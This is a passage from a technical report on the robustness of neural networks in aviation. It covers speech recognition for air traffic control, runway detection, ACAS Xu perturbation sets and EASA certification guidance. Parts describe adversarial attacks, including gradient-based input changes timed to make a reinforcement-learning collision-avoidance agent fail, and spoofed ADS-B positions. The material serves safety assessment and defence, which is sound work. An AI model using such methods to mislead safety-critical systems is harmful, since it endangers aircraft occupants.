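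The report labels the amount of shortening "noise intensity", so a reader could mistake its graphs for evidence about static or engine noise. The consortium examined changes in the signal's loudness only in a small exercise with a proof tool. In one recording, the words "thank you" stayed stable up to the largest change it tried. Hardware limits stopped the search before it reached a level that altered the transcript.

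This falls short of the project's own requirements, which included complex background noise. The conference slides set the accepted sound quality at 3.8 on PESQ, a standard speech-quality scale with a maximum of about 4.5, which means fairly good audio. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) describes real radio traffic as often muffled, with rapid speech, static, radio interference and echo. A model could therefore meet the sound-quality requirement and still fail on the calls that controllers find hard to understand.

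It is also unclear how much the results depend on the particular training run. Repeating the training would have shown this, but the networks didn't fit in the memory of the project's graphics processor, and the consortium estimated that one run on ordinary processors would take 2,000 days.

### What one wrong digit does

The word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose a controller says "Lufthansa four one two descend flight level two five zero". A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet, so this ten-word call clears the aircraft to about 25,000 feet. If the software writes "nine" instead of "five", the altitude is wrong and the word error rate is 10%, exactly the MLEAP target. Leaving out the word "flight" would also give 10% but do no harm.

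With the wrong digit, the label on the controller's screen shows 29,000 feet. The pilot, who heard the controller directly, continues down to 25,000. Aircraft at these levels may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and a conflict detection tool that relies on the label would not check the last 4,000 feet of the descent. A plausibility check might also miss the error, because both levels would be sensible for an aircraft descending from 33,000 feet.

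The same digit error can also hide a pilot's mistake from software that checks readbacks. If the pilot wrongly repeats "two nine zero" and the software wrongly transcribes the controller's instruction as "two nine zero", the two transcripts match and the software raises no alarm. If each of a flight level's three digits had an independent 2% chance of error, about one flight level in 17 would be wrong.

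Speech recognition software can transcribe most words correctly and still miss or misreport callsigns that controllers need. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition in which 22 teams received 40 hours of transcribed speech and then processed five more hours. The best team had a word error rate of 7.62% and an F1 score of 82.41% for finding callsigns. The F1 score combines the share of reported callsigns that were correct with the share of spoken callsigns that the software found. Pilots' speech was twice as hard to transcribe as controllers' speech.

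The gap was wider in *Improving callsign recognition with air-surveillance data in air-traffic communication* (2021), which used recordings from LiveATC, a network of local receivers that stream radio traffic. Before correction with surveillance data, the word error rate was 28.0% overall and 28.5% within callsigns, but the software got only 41.3% of callsigns completely right. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a four-word callsign would be completely right about 26% of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because the errors cluster in the worst recordings.

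Surveillance data can help correct callsigns because only a limited number of aircraft are in range, and the software can favour their callsigns. There is no comparable list for flight levels, since several are usually possible for the same aircraft. A correction method that works well for callsigns can therefore miss a wrong digit in a flight level.

More training data reduces errors. *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications* (2020) reported an average word error rate of 7.75% over four databases after training on more than 170 hours of air traffic speech, and concluded that this much data minimised the effect of accents. Later work still found large differences between recording conditions. One of the models in *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) was competitive on recordings of controllers in Prague and Vienna,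 who spoke close to a microphone, but did worse on recordings from the British and Icelandic air navigation services, which included pilots. An average over both kinds of recording would hide the worse performance on recordings that include pilots, whose speech a readback check must recognise.

Fast speech, accents and poor radio reception occur every day, so these failures can all happen without an attacker.

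### Trajectory prediction and surveillance errors

Trajectory predictors use the positions, speeds and altitudes that radar and aircraft transponders report. Small errors in these values can grow over the prediction period. Some transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet, so rounding can make the difference between two reports wrong by up to 100 feet. If the reports are 12 seconds apart, the calculated rate of climb can be wrong by up to 500 feet per minute, and projecting that rate over five minutes can give an altitude error of up to 2,500 feet.

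Conventional trackers reduce this problem by averaging over many reports. A learned predictor may smooth the track in its own way, or it may respond strongly to the last few values. Accuracy is usually measured as average error on recorded flights, which doesn't distinguish between the two. That average reflects the ordinary noise in the recordings, but not the effect of a drifting sensor or a falsified position. To measure those effects, developers have to alter the recorded tracks, run the predictor again and compare the forecasts.

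Such changes can arise without any attack on the network. Many aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. The broadcasts are not authenticated, so a receiver cannot confirm from the message alone who sent it. Interference with satellite navigation can also make a legitimate transmitter broadcast a wrong position. Faking a broadcast or interfering with navigation requires no knowledge of the model that will use the data, but an arbitrary false position is a much cruder disturbance than one designed against a particular network.

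### An attack on a conflict resolution agent

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, measured the effect of a designed disturbance. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets the agent try actions in a simulator and rewards good results. The agent guided one aircraft to a target through traffic on fixed routes. At each step it chose one of nine combinations of speed change (speed up, slow down or hold) and heading change (turn left, turn right or hold).

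The agent had two neural networks, one that estimated progress towards the target and one that estimated safety. Each had three main hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 32 neurons. Both received the same 20 numbers, which described the three nearest aircraft, the agent's own aircraft and the target. If the action with the best combined score looked too unsafe, the agent chose another.

In 500 simulated cases with ten routes, this agent had a collision rate of 2.0% without any attack, counting near mid-air collisions. A conventional agent without the separate safety network had a rate of 15.0%. The improvement is large, but 2.0% is still far above what an aviation authority could accept. The simulation was also very simple, with only two dimensions and other aircraft that never changed heading or speed.

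Wang and colleagues then altered the 20 inputs in the direction most likely to disturb the agent's decision, using the one-step gradient method that Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced for images. Collisions and losses of separation became more frequent as the changes grew. With changes of up to 0.03, attacking only the roughly 25% of steps where the agent strongly preferred one action raised the collision rate as much as attacking every step. An attack aimed only at delaying the aircraft also caused more collisions, because the aircraft spent longer in traffic.

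Wang and colleagues don't convert the 0.03 into miles or knots. If a position input ran from 0 to 1 across a sector 100 nautical miles wide, 0.03 would be three nautical miles. That would be a large error, because controllers commonly keep en route aircraft five nautical miles apart.

The attacker must know the networks' internal constants to calculate the changes, and must see the agent's preferences to choose when to make them. The attacker must also alter inputs from different sources. False ADS-B messages could in principle affect the 12 numbers that describe other aircraft, but the remaining eight come from the agent's own navigation and flight plan. An intruder inside the aircraft's systems could change all 20, but would have simpler ways to cause harm.

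Wang and colleagues' "uniform random attack" alters the inputs at random moments, but the changes themselves are deliberate, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of ordinary sensor noise. Noise of the same size would probably do less damage. But with only 20 inputs, the worst change to a roughly linear score is just 4.5 times as effective as a typical random one. The gap is much larger for an image, which has many more inputs.

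Among four agents, only the best one got significantly worse as the timed attacks became more frequent. Wang and colleagues explain that the best agent's safety estimates were accurate enough for the attacker to use them to time its attacks. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that better agents are generally more fragile, because the attack was tailored to the separate safety network, which two of the other agents lacked, and the three weaker agents already had collision rates above 10%.

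They recommend making such a system's decisions explainable while keeping its design hidden from users. Secrecy would stop this exact attack, but it may not stop an attacker who trains a similar network and uses it to design the changes. Changes designed for one image network often affect others trained on the same data, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on whether such changes carry over between reinforcement learning agents. Testing would be needed to show that a traffic agent is not vulnerable in the same way.

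Collision avoidance networks have failures that need no attacker at all, including the counterexamples that proof tools have found in the ACAS Xu networks.

### Runway detection

Outside researchers mostly cannot study the networks that companies use for landing. *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public set of runway images, reported that there was little published work on deep learning for runway detection. It also reported that the companies with working demonstrators, such as Airbus and Daedalean, had not disclosed their networks or training data. The public measurements therefore come mainly from research models, and they show which failures can occur but not how often they would occur in a product.

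A runway detector usually draws a box around the runway. Researchers score the box by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 1, and a common threshold for accepting a detection is 0.5. *VerifIoU* (2024) calculated how far a brightness change of up to 0.002 could lower this score for images along a landing approach from the LARD dataset. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that change is about half the smallest step an 8-bit camera can record. The effect was slight for most of the images shown, but for one the lowest possible score was 0.34. A box of the correct size would get that score if it were shifted sideways by about half its width.

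That number is a calculated lower limit, not an observed failure. The method overestimates how much the output can vary, so the real score might never fall that low. The network was also a toy model. Still, the instability appeared when the aircraft was too far from the runway, so that part of the approach deserves attention.

Distance matters partly because the runway fills fewer pixels early in the approach, so an error of a given number of pixels can be serious then but trivial near the ground. Shifting the box sideways by 10 pixels cuts the IoU to 0.33 when the runway is 20 pixels wide, but only to 0.95 when it is 400 pixels wide.

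The box is only the first step in estimating the aircraft's position. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a system in which the network proposes several possible runways, each with a confidence score and a set of key points in the image. The software keeps the most confident proposal above a threshold, matches its points to the known coordinates of the real runway, and uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position.

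Small changes can cause errors at two places in this chain. If two proposals have nearly equal confidence, a slight change can make the software switch from one to the other, perhaps to a parallel runway. The geometric calculation can also magnify a one-pixel error. Suppose a 45-metre-wide runway appears 15 pixels wide from three kilometres away. If the network measures 16 pixels, an estimate from the width alone puts the aircraft about 190 metres too close. At 500 metres, where the runway is 90 pixels wide, one extra pixel changes the estimate by less than six metres. A real system uses more points and would do better, but a requirement on the box alone wouldn't limit the position error.

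### Taxiing, weather and inspection

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tested a network that identifies objects on the runway. The researchers used a proof tool to check whether any input change within a set limit could alter the network's answer. The share of cases in which the tool proved that no such change could do so stayed about the same when they allowed larger brightness changes, but fell dramatically when they allowed more noise.

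This is consistent with the brightness result for runway detection, since choosing a class is a different task from placing the edges of a box. It also doesn't mean that ordinary camera noise would often mislead the taxiing network. A brightness change alters all the pixels together, but noise can change each one separately, so a proof about noise has to cover the worst combination of pixel changes. Random noise would almost never produce that combination. An attacker could produce it, but would need to know the network well and alter the image between the camera and the computer.

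A change to the scene itself requires less access to the aircraft. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 security test in which a few small stickers on the ground could send a self-driving car into the opposite lane. A similar attack on a landing system would need markings that its camera could see and that worked from changing distances and angles. The car result makes this a reasonable concern, but the test did not involve a runway detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks among three significant challenges for the field.

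Weather is usually a much larger change. *Vision-Language Modeling with Regularized Spatial Transformer Networks for All Weather Crosswind Landing* (2024), a paper from Honeywell, describes a network trained on generated images of landings in harsh weather. The network removes the weather from the picture so that a pilot can see the runway more clearly on a display. The paper also addresses crosswind landings, in which the aircraft points partly into the wind and its camera views the runway at an angle. That distortion made it harder to locate the runway and give reliable warnings. A landing system's declared operating conditions should address both problems. Simulated weather is useful for testing rare conditions, but the value of the tests depends on how closely the simulated fog or rain resembles what a real camera records.

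The MLEAP consortium tested a network with about seven million parameters that finds dents in photographs of aircraft. It added motion blur, random noise and brightness to the photographs in increasing steps, which quickly became extreme. Detection did not hold up under any of the three. Dents lit with an LED lamp were easier to find in the original photographs, and the network could still detect them at slightly higher levels of blur and noise than dents in ambient light.

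But the steps were coarse. The standard deviation of the random noise rose by 0.1 at each step. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, the first step alone would typically change a pixel by about 25 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image. The network's average precision was also only about 62% on the original photographs. The test shows that heavy degradation makes an already unreliable network fail, but not whether a barely visible change would do the same.

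## Which input changes should a model have to withstand?

The MLEAP tests on photographs of dents began with noise of about 25 brightness levels out of 255, while the analysis of the runway detector allowed a change of only half a level. A network could pass one of these tests and fail the other, so calling it robust is meaningful only if the developer states which changes it withstands. The collection of input changes that a model must withstand is called the *perturbation set*. Every network is robust if the set contains no changes, but only a network that always gives the same answer is robust if the set contains every possible input.

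The input changes that an aviation model has to withstand should be based on the errors its sensors and data links produce, so European guidance asks for perturbation levels that represent the operational design domain. A round number chosen for convenience can differ greatly from the size of those errors, as it does for the ACAS Xu networks.

### What an epsilon of 0.01 allows

The published files for these networks list the constants that scale each input. The software divides distances by 60,261 feet, angles by 360 degrees, the aircraft's own speed by 1,100 feet per second and the intruder's by 1,200. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 in the maximum norm therefore allows changes of up to 603 feet in distance, 3.6 degrees in angle, 11 feet per second in the aircraft's own speed and 12 in the intruder's.

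The American rule for ADS-B transmitters (eCFR, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*) requires position errors below 0.05 nautical miles (304 feet) and velocity errors below 10 metres per second (33 feet per second). These are conventionally 95% limits, so about one report in 20 may exceed them. Errors in position and velocity also cause errors in the angles. A sideways error of 304 feet in an intruder's reported position changes the calculated bearing greatly when the intruder is close, but very little at long range.

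| Input | Change allowed by 0.01 | Error at the ADS-B limit | Equivalent $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 603 ft | 304 ft | 0.005 |
| Bearing of an intruder 50,000 ft away | 3.6° | 0.35° | 0.001 |
| Bearing of an intruder 2,000 ft away | 3.6° | 8.7° | 0.024 |
| Heading of an intruder flying at 700 ft/s | 3.6° | 2.7° | 0.007 |
| Heading of an intruder flying at 200 ft/s | 3.6° | 9.4° | 0.026 |
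| Speed of the intruder | 12 ft/s | 33 ft/s | 0.027 |

No single $\varepsilon$ fits all six rows. A value of 0.01 is ten times too large for the bearing of a distant intruder, yet covers only about a third of the possible speed error. Raising it to 0.027 would cover the speed error but would also allow the range to change by 1,600 feet. The table includes only the intruder's errors. If the aircraft's own position is also wrong by 304 feet in the opposite direction, the range error doubles to 608 feet. The figures also differ for other sensors. For example, the collision avoidance equipment on today's airliners measures bearing with a directional antenna, which is too imprecise for advising turns, so the equipment advises only climbs and descents.

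A developer could give each input its own limit. It is more accurate to apply the errors to the position $p$ and velocity $v$, and then calculate the network's inputs from the result:

$$x' = T(p + e,\; v + u), \qquad \lVert e\rVert \le 304 \text{ ft}, \quad \lVert u\rVert \le 33 \text{ ft/s}.$$

Here $T$ converts positions and velocities into range, angles and speeds, so the allowance for bearing automatically grows as the intruder approaches. A different choice of inputs can make this simpler. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained networks that receive the intruder's position as feet ahead and feet to the side. They chose these inputs to make whole encounters easier to analyze, but the choice also means that a given position error changes the inputs by the same amount at every distance.

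The MathWorks tutorial *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* (2026) defines its input changes as percentages of the aircraft's real speeds. In its example, the intruder is 15,000 feet to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. The tutorial proves that this advisory stays the same when both speeds change by up to 3% (about 30 feet per second, close to the ADS-B limit), and also by up to 8%. At 25%, a search finds an encounter where the network outputs "clear of conflict". MathWorks calls this an adversarial example but notes that the output makes sense, because the intruder is now so slow that no turn is necessary. The 25% perturbation set therefore includes an encounter with a different correct answer. The tutorial doesn't vary the range or angles, so even its 3% result doesn't cover the full ADS-B error.

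The changed inputs should also be ones that can occur. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists a test region for the ACAS Xu networks in which the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, or 678 knots. The industry standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds only up to 600 knots, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). A simplified open-source version of the system instead leaves out changes that can occur. It fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, so no result about its networks can cover a speed error.

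### Delay, rounding and missing data

The position limit of 304 feet applies at the moment of measurement. The ADS-B rule allows the aircraft up to 2.0 seconds to transmit the position and requires it to correct for all but 0.6 seconds of that delay by extrapolating. An intruder flying at 700 feet per second covers 420 feet in 0.6 seconds, so the delay can cause a larger error than the measurement. The reported position lags behind the aircraft, so the perturbation set should extend further ahead of the reported position than behind it.

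Ground systems can have longer gaps between updates. Alford's presentation on the European requirements, *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, gives a maximum measurement interval of eight seconds where controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. Suppose the software extrapolates in a straight line while an aircraft at 700 feet per second turns at 1.5 degrees per second. After eight seconds, the estimated position is about 590 feet off. If the next update doesn't arrive, the error reaches about 2,300 feet after 16 seconds. A missing value can be worse if the software replaces it with a default. Entering zero for a fast intruder's speed is a large change, so developers need to list such cases separately.

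Rounding can even determine which network runs. ACAS Xu selects a network partly by the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. *Reluplex* (2017) lists networks for times of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 feet above and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and vertical separation counts as lost at 100 feet. The time is then 36 seconds. If rounded altitude reports make the descent rate wrong by up to 500 feet per minute, as in the earlier trajectory example, the calculated time can range from 27 to 54 seconds. If the software chooses the nearest listed value, it may use the network for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. A perturbation set that covers only the five numerical inputs does not include this error, so a developer has to check all three networks.

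The set must also have an outer limit. Besides the 95% accuracy, the ADS-B rule requires a containment radius under 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 feet). The probability that the true position is outside this radius must be at most one in ten million, per hour or per report. A set based on this radius leaves out far fewer errors, but is four times as wide. It still doesn't cover equipment malfunctions, which the rule allows to cause false or misleading transmissions up to once per 100,000 flight hours. MITRE, an American research organisation, compared the integrity of ADS-B and radar positions under "reasonable worst case fault conditions". It judged that integrity categories with radii of roughly 0.6 nautical miles near airports and one nautical mile en route seemed adequate. One nautical mile corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for ACAS Xu, and a useful collision avoidance network will often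 have to change its advisory over that distance.

Developers of ground tools can start from existing requirements for surveillance data. CAA's *Surveillance data performance requirements* obliges air navigation service providers to define how accurate, intact and timely their surveillance data must be, and to verify that they meet these requirements. The figures may change, because EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* (2026) invited comments on a new edition of the European specification until 26 August.

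### Errors that last from one update to the next

The European specification distinguishes ordinary errors, large spurious ones and correlated ones. Alford notes that a run of errors in the same direction may invalidate a controller's predictions, because the whole displayed track is then offset from the real one. A simple model of the error at time $t_k$ is

$$e_k = b + d\,t_k + n_k,$$

where $b$ is a constant bias, $d$ is the rate of drift and $n_k$ is noise that varies independently from one update to the next.

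Averaging reduces only the noise. If the noise is typically 150 feet, averaging ten updates reduces it to about 47 feet, but a bias of 150 feet stays the same. A constant bias doesn't affect the calculated speed, because it cancels when the software subtracts one position from the next. A drift of 30 feet per second makes the calculated speed wrong by 30 feet per second for as long as it lasts, and the track still looks smooth. Noise in two positions one second apart can make the speed wrong by hundreds of feet per second, but this error changes at the next update and a filter can remove most of it.

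Several aircraft can also share an error. If one radar's bearing is wrong by 0.1 degrees, an aircraft 60 nautical miles away appears about 0.1 nautical miles out of place. A second aircraft beside it, tracked by the same radar, has almost the same error, so the measured distance between them is nearly correct. If a different radar tracks the second aircraft, the errors don't cancel. A conflict detection tool therefore needs a perturbation set for pairs of aircraft, because separate limits for each aircraft would be the same in both situations.

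The persistence of an input error matters because a collision avoidance system issues a new advisory about once a second. If independent noise causes a wrong advisory in one update out of 100, the probability of five wrong advisories in a row is one in ten billion. With a persistent bias, it could be close to one in 100. Irfan and colleagues found that their networks were not locally robust everywhere, yet their analysis of complete encounters showed that, under certain assumptions about how the aircraft move, aircraft following the advisories would not collide. A wrong turn that lasts one second changes the heading by at most three degrees, and the next advisory can correct it, whereas a bias can produce the same wrong advisory every second.

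A network may add persistent errors of its own. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) assesses the safety of a camera system that detects other aircraft, including the connection between the network and a tracking filter. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so a network that misses an aircraft in one image will probably miss it in the next. A filter designed for independent errors would then give too much weight to the repeated result.

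### Fog, glare and a dirty lens

For camera images, limits on individual pixels describe weather badly. A common formula for haze mixes each pixel's brightness $x_i$ with the brightness $a$ of the haze:

$$x_i' = t\,x_i + (1-t)\,a, \qquad t = e^{-3D/V},$$

where $D$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility. With a runway three kilometres away, a visibility of ten kilometres and a haze brightness of 0.7, white markings go from 0.8 to 0.74 and the asphalt goes from 0.3 to 0.54. The contrast between them falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the markings are still visible.

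A maximum-norm set needs an $\varepsilon$ of 0.24 to include this hazy image. But it then also includes an image whose markings have darkened to 0.56 and whose asphalt has brightened to 0.54, so the markings have practically vanished and no network could locate them. The set also contains many speckled patterns that haze never produces. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to exclude those images would also exclude the hazy one.

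A dirty lens causes a similar problem. A smudge that turns 1% of the pixels from white to black produces the largest possible change in the maximum norm, even though the other pixels are unchanged. In the Euclidean norm, the smudge is as large as changing every pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white. Neither norm shows whether the smudge covers the runway. Glare also strongly affects one part of the image, and its location depends on the positions of the sun and the camera.

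*Parametric perturbations* avoid this by describing the physical cause. The set consists of all images $g(x, \theta)$, where $g$ is a formula or simulator and $\theta$ is a short list of conditions, each with stated limits. For haze, $\theta$ could be the visibility, from three kilometres upwards. For a smudge, it could be the position, size and darkness. These values have units that a pilot or weather observer would recognise, and testers can vary one or two of them in small steps. The correct answer can also change with the conditions. If the camera tilts, the runway moves in the image, and the network's box should move with it.

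The conditions a model has to withstand must be specific enough to test. For the aircraft inspection model in the MLEAP project, slides from the EASA conference limit the domain to pictures with "acceptable lighting and blur conditions" and add that outdoor weather affects both. To test such a model, a developer would have to replace "acceptable" with a range of light levels and a maximum blur in pixels.

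The parametric approach covers only the changes its formula can produce. Real fog is patchy, and a wet lens bends light as well as blocking it. Allowing each pixel in the simulated image to vary slightly, perhaps by one or two brightness levels, covers rounding and some camera noise. It doesn't correct a poor model of fog, so developers still need to compare the simulated images with real ones.

### Are adversarial examples a safety matter?

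One argument is that adversarial examples are a matter for security specialists rather than safety assessment, because safety assessment weighs failures by their probability and random noise almost never produces an adversarial example. For the earlier score with 1,000 inputs and a margin of 0.5, the probability that random changes of 0.01 alter the answer is less than one in $10^{54}$. A camera taking 30 images a second for a billion flight hours would take only about $10^{14}$ images. On this view, someone has to search for an input that causes the failure, so the right defence is access controls and authentication.

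European law makes a similar distinction. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that the Act's robustness requirement concerns unintentional errors and faults, while its cybersecurity requirement concerns deliberate attacks. They call this distinction artificial because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes. The AI Act leaves most aviation products to aviation law, but the same division can arise in a company that assigns safety and security to different departments. An input change may then go untested because each department considers it the other's responsibility.

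Independent noise on thousands of inputs is unlikely to produce the worst-case change, but the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so random noise soon produces it. For these networks, withstanding ordinary noise is in practice the same as withstanding deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

Bias and drift are not random, even when there are many inputs. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 weights are 0.1 and 400 are −0.1, and a change in lighting raises every input by 0.01. The score shifts by 0.2, about six times as much as it typically would under random noise, and it does so in every image until the light changes. This is a good reason to include biases and lighting changes in a safety assessment, but a weaker reason to include every possible pattern of pixel changes, since the shift is only a fifth of the worst case.

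Another reply is that attackers can falsify surveillance messages, and a false position can cause a collision however a company classifies the cause. However, the defences against large falsifications are authentication and comparison with radar, not robustness, because a large falsification would mislead a lookup table as easily as a neural network. Robustness helps against small falsifications, which would pass a comparison with radar because they are no larger than normal errors. An attacker who can shift a position by only 300 feet gains little if the network's advisory is stable over that distance. For cameras, the risk of attack is a weak reason to require robustness to every pattern of pixels, because markings on the ground are the more realistic threat, and a parametric set can describe them by their size, position and pattern.

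A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on the cause of a change. If a model withstands every position error up to 304 feet, it also withstands a software fault or an unknown type of interference that produces an error of that size, and nobody has to estimate how probable the fault is. With a few surveillance inputs, protecting against the worst change is little harder than protecting against a typical one, because the worst is only about twice as harmful. With images, it is much harder, since the model has to withstand vast numbers of patterns that no fault would produce. For any model, the guarantee covers only changes within the chosen set, so it doesn't apply when a faulty transmitter reports a position three miles away.

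## What do regulators and draft standards ask for today?

EASA asks developers to state how much disturbance a model must withstand and to verify that it does, but lets them set the figures. These requests are still guidance, but EASA is turning them into rules. The industry standard meant to accompany the rules was still a draft in late October 2026.

These documents differ in legal force. EU regulations bind companies and authorities directly. EASA supplements them with acceptable means of compliance, which a company may follow or replace with an equivalent method. A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment, and in a concept paper EASA indicates what it expects to ask for later. Industry standards are voluntary, but authorities can accept one as a route to approval, as they have with DO-178C.

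Regulation (EU) 2017/373 legally requires air navigation service providers to assess the safety of changes to their systems, whatever the technology. It therefore applies to air traffic control tools that contain neural networks, but it has no criteria written for trained models.

### The W-shaped process

Conventional aviation development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down the left arm from system requirements to detailed design and code, then up the right arm through tests that each check the opposite step on the left. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) argues that this fixed order doesn't suit AI, because developers train a model, test it, correct the data and train again. Christensen still wants any new standard to be compatible with the V, since the industry knows it well.

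EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean proposed a W-shaped process in 2020, and EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* carried it further. It adds a second V for the learned part of the system. The steps are:

1. Set the requirements for the component that contains the model, including its operational design domain (ODD).
2. Collect, label and check the data.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the levels of performance to reach.
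4. Train the model and compare candidates on validation data.
5. Verify the trained model on separate test data.
6. Convert it for the hardware it will run on.
7. Verify the converted version, called the inference model.
8. Check that the work on data, training and verification was complete.
9. Verify the requirements of the finished component.

The model is verified both before and after conversion because conversion can alter it. The operational hardware may use less precise arithmetic than the computers that trained the network. If the costs of two advisories differ by 0.003 and the conversion shifts each by up to 0.002, their order can reverse. The converted network will usually agree with the original, but it may disagree near the decision boundaries, where small input changes can already change the advisory.

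### EASA's objectives on stability and robustness

The most detailed public account of EASA's expectations is its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024 and usually called Concept Paper Issue 02. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work in a team with them. EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance. It consists largely of numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Many objectives come with "anticipated" means of compliance, which are EASA's current ideas about acceptable evidence.

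EASA separates *stability*, which concerns expected fluctuations such as sensor noise, from *robustness*, which concerns adverse conditions. Five objectives deal with them directly.

| Objective | Subject | Disturbances or test cases EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Stability of the learning algorithm | Changed or mislabelled training data, different random starting weights |
| LM-12 | Stability of the trained model | Input fluctuations such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD |
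| LM-13 | Robustness of the trained model | Edge and corner cases such as snow or fog, out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial cases |
| IMP-09 | Stability of the inference model | Input fluctuations such as sensor noise, throughout the ODD |
| IMP-10 | Robustness of the inference model | Edge and corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs |

Applicants set the figures for these tests under another objective, LM-02. EASA asks them to record metrics for stability and robustness, with acceptable levels for each, in their planning documents. Setting the levels early stops a developer from choosing a threshold after training because the network happens to meet it. For example, an applicant could promise that a trajectory predictor will meet the earlier tolerance, 300 feet for speed errors of up to 5 knots, in 99.9% of test cases. EASA doesn't suggest a value for any of these three numbers. It notes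 that acceptable levels generally depend on the use, and that the perturbations in stability tests should be representative of the ODD.

LM-11 is about the training process, not the finished network. To satisfy it, a developer could train ten networks from different starting weights, with a few labels changed, and compare their outputs on the same encounters. If all ten are equally accurate on average but disagree about a particular encounter, the chosen network's output there depended on chance. However, ten networks that agree may all be equally sensitive to noise, so LM-11 can't replace LM-12. Repeated training can also be impractical, as it was for the MLEAP consortium's speech networks.

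LM-12 and IMP-09 are demanding because they apply to the whole ODD, which contains far too many inputs to test. EASA asks for ordinary, edge and corner cases. An edge case has a rare value of one ODD parameter, such as a very low sun, while a corner case combines rare values of two or more. For the model's general performance, EASA asks for coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five levels each give 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 pairs of values. Covering all of these is feasible, but the tests can still miss a failure that occurs only with a low sun, a wet runway and a dirty lens together. For stability, EASA asks for coverage of the ODD but doesn't define what counts as covered.

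### What LM-13 means by adversarial

Under LM-13, EASA anticipates three kinds of test for the trained model: tests in difficult conditions near the edge of the ODD but still inside it, such as snow or fog for a camera; tests with out-of-distribution inputs; and "adversarial" tests, which EASA describes as cases "not based on the requirements" that may affect the expected behaviour.

This description is much broader than the usual one in research because it doesn't require the change to be small or the result of a deliberate search. Entering a zero for a missing speed could count as an adversarial case, and so could running a gradient attack on every pixel. An applicant could therefore report adversarial testing without having looked for the worst small change.

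EASA suggests using an optimisation tool to search the permitted input changes for one that makes the network fail, as an attacker would. EASA's example is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which suits ReLU networks because each neuron is either on or off and the rest of the calculation is linear. The developer can then add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain the network.

Once a network has been retrained on a set of cases, developers can no longer use those cases to test how it handles unfamiliar inputs. EASA warns more generally that going back to improve the data or the training may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. A developer who repeats the cycle of attack and retraining five times may need five new test sets, which is a lot of work when someone has to transcribe each hour of radio traffic by hand.

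EASA also calls formal methods (mathematical proof) a promising means of meeting LM-13, but adds that they currently appear to be "limited to local evaluations". An applicant could prove that a network withstands every permitted change around each of 10,000 encounters without proving anything about the encounters in between. EASA's remark fits camera networks well but is too pessimistic for ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, so developers can divide the whole domain into small regions and attempt a proof for each.

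The test cases listed under IMP-10 do not include adversarial ones, so it does not explicitly require a new search for them after the network is converted. Another objective partly fills this gap. Under IMP-06, the applicant should verify that conversion has not harmed the properties established earlier, and EASA expects this to need specific methods such as proof. Whether those properties must include resistance to adversarial cases depends on what the applicant wrote down.

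### Limits on average error

LM-04 asks for something that is easy to confuse with robustness. The applicant should provide *generalisation bounds*, which limit the gap $G$ between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. EASA gives a classic formula. For $N$ training examples and a type of model with capacity $d$ (its VC dimension, which measures how complicated a set of labels it can fit), the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

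$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With a capacity of 10,000, a million examples and a $\delta$ of 1%, the limit is 0.23. The guarantee therefore allows a network with no errors in training to be wrong in 23% of cases in service. Reducing the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data, and points instead to limits that use a large, separate test set.

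Even a tight bound would not establish robustness, because it limits only the average error on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A network can meet the bound and still give wrong advice for a small set of inputs close to an encounter it handles correctly.

### Monitoring and security

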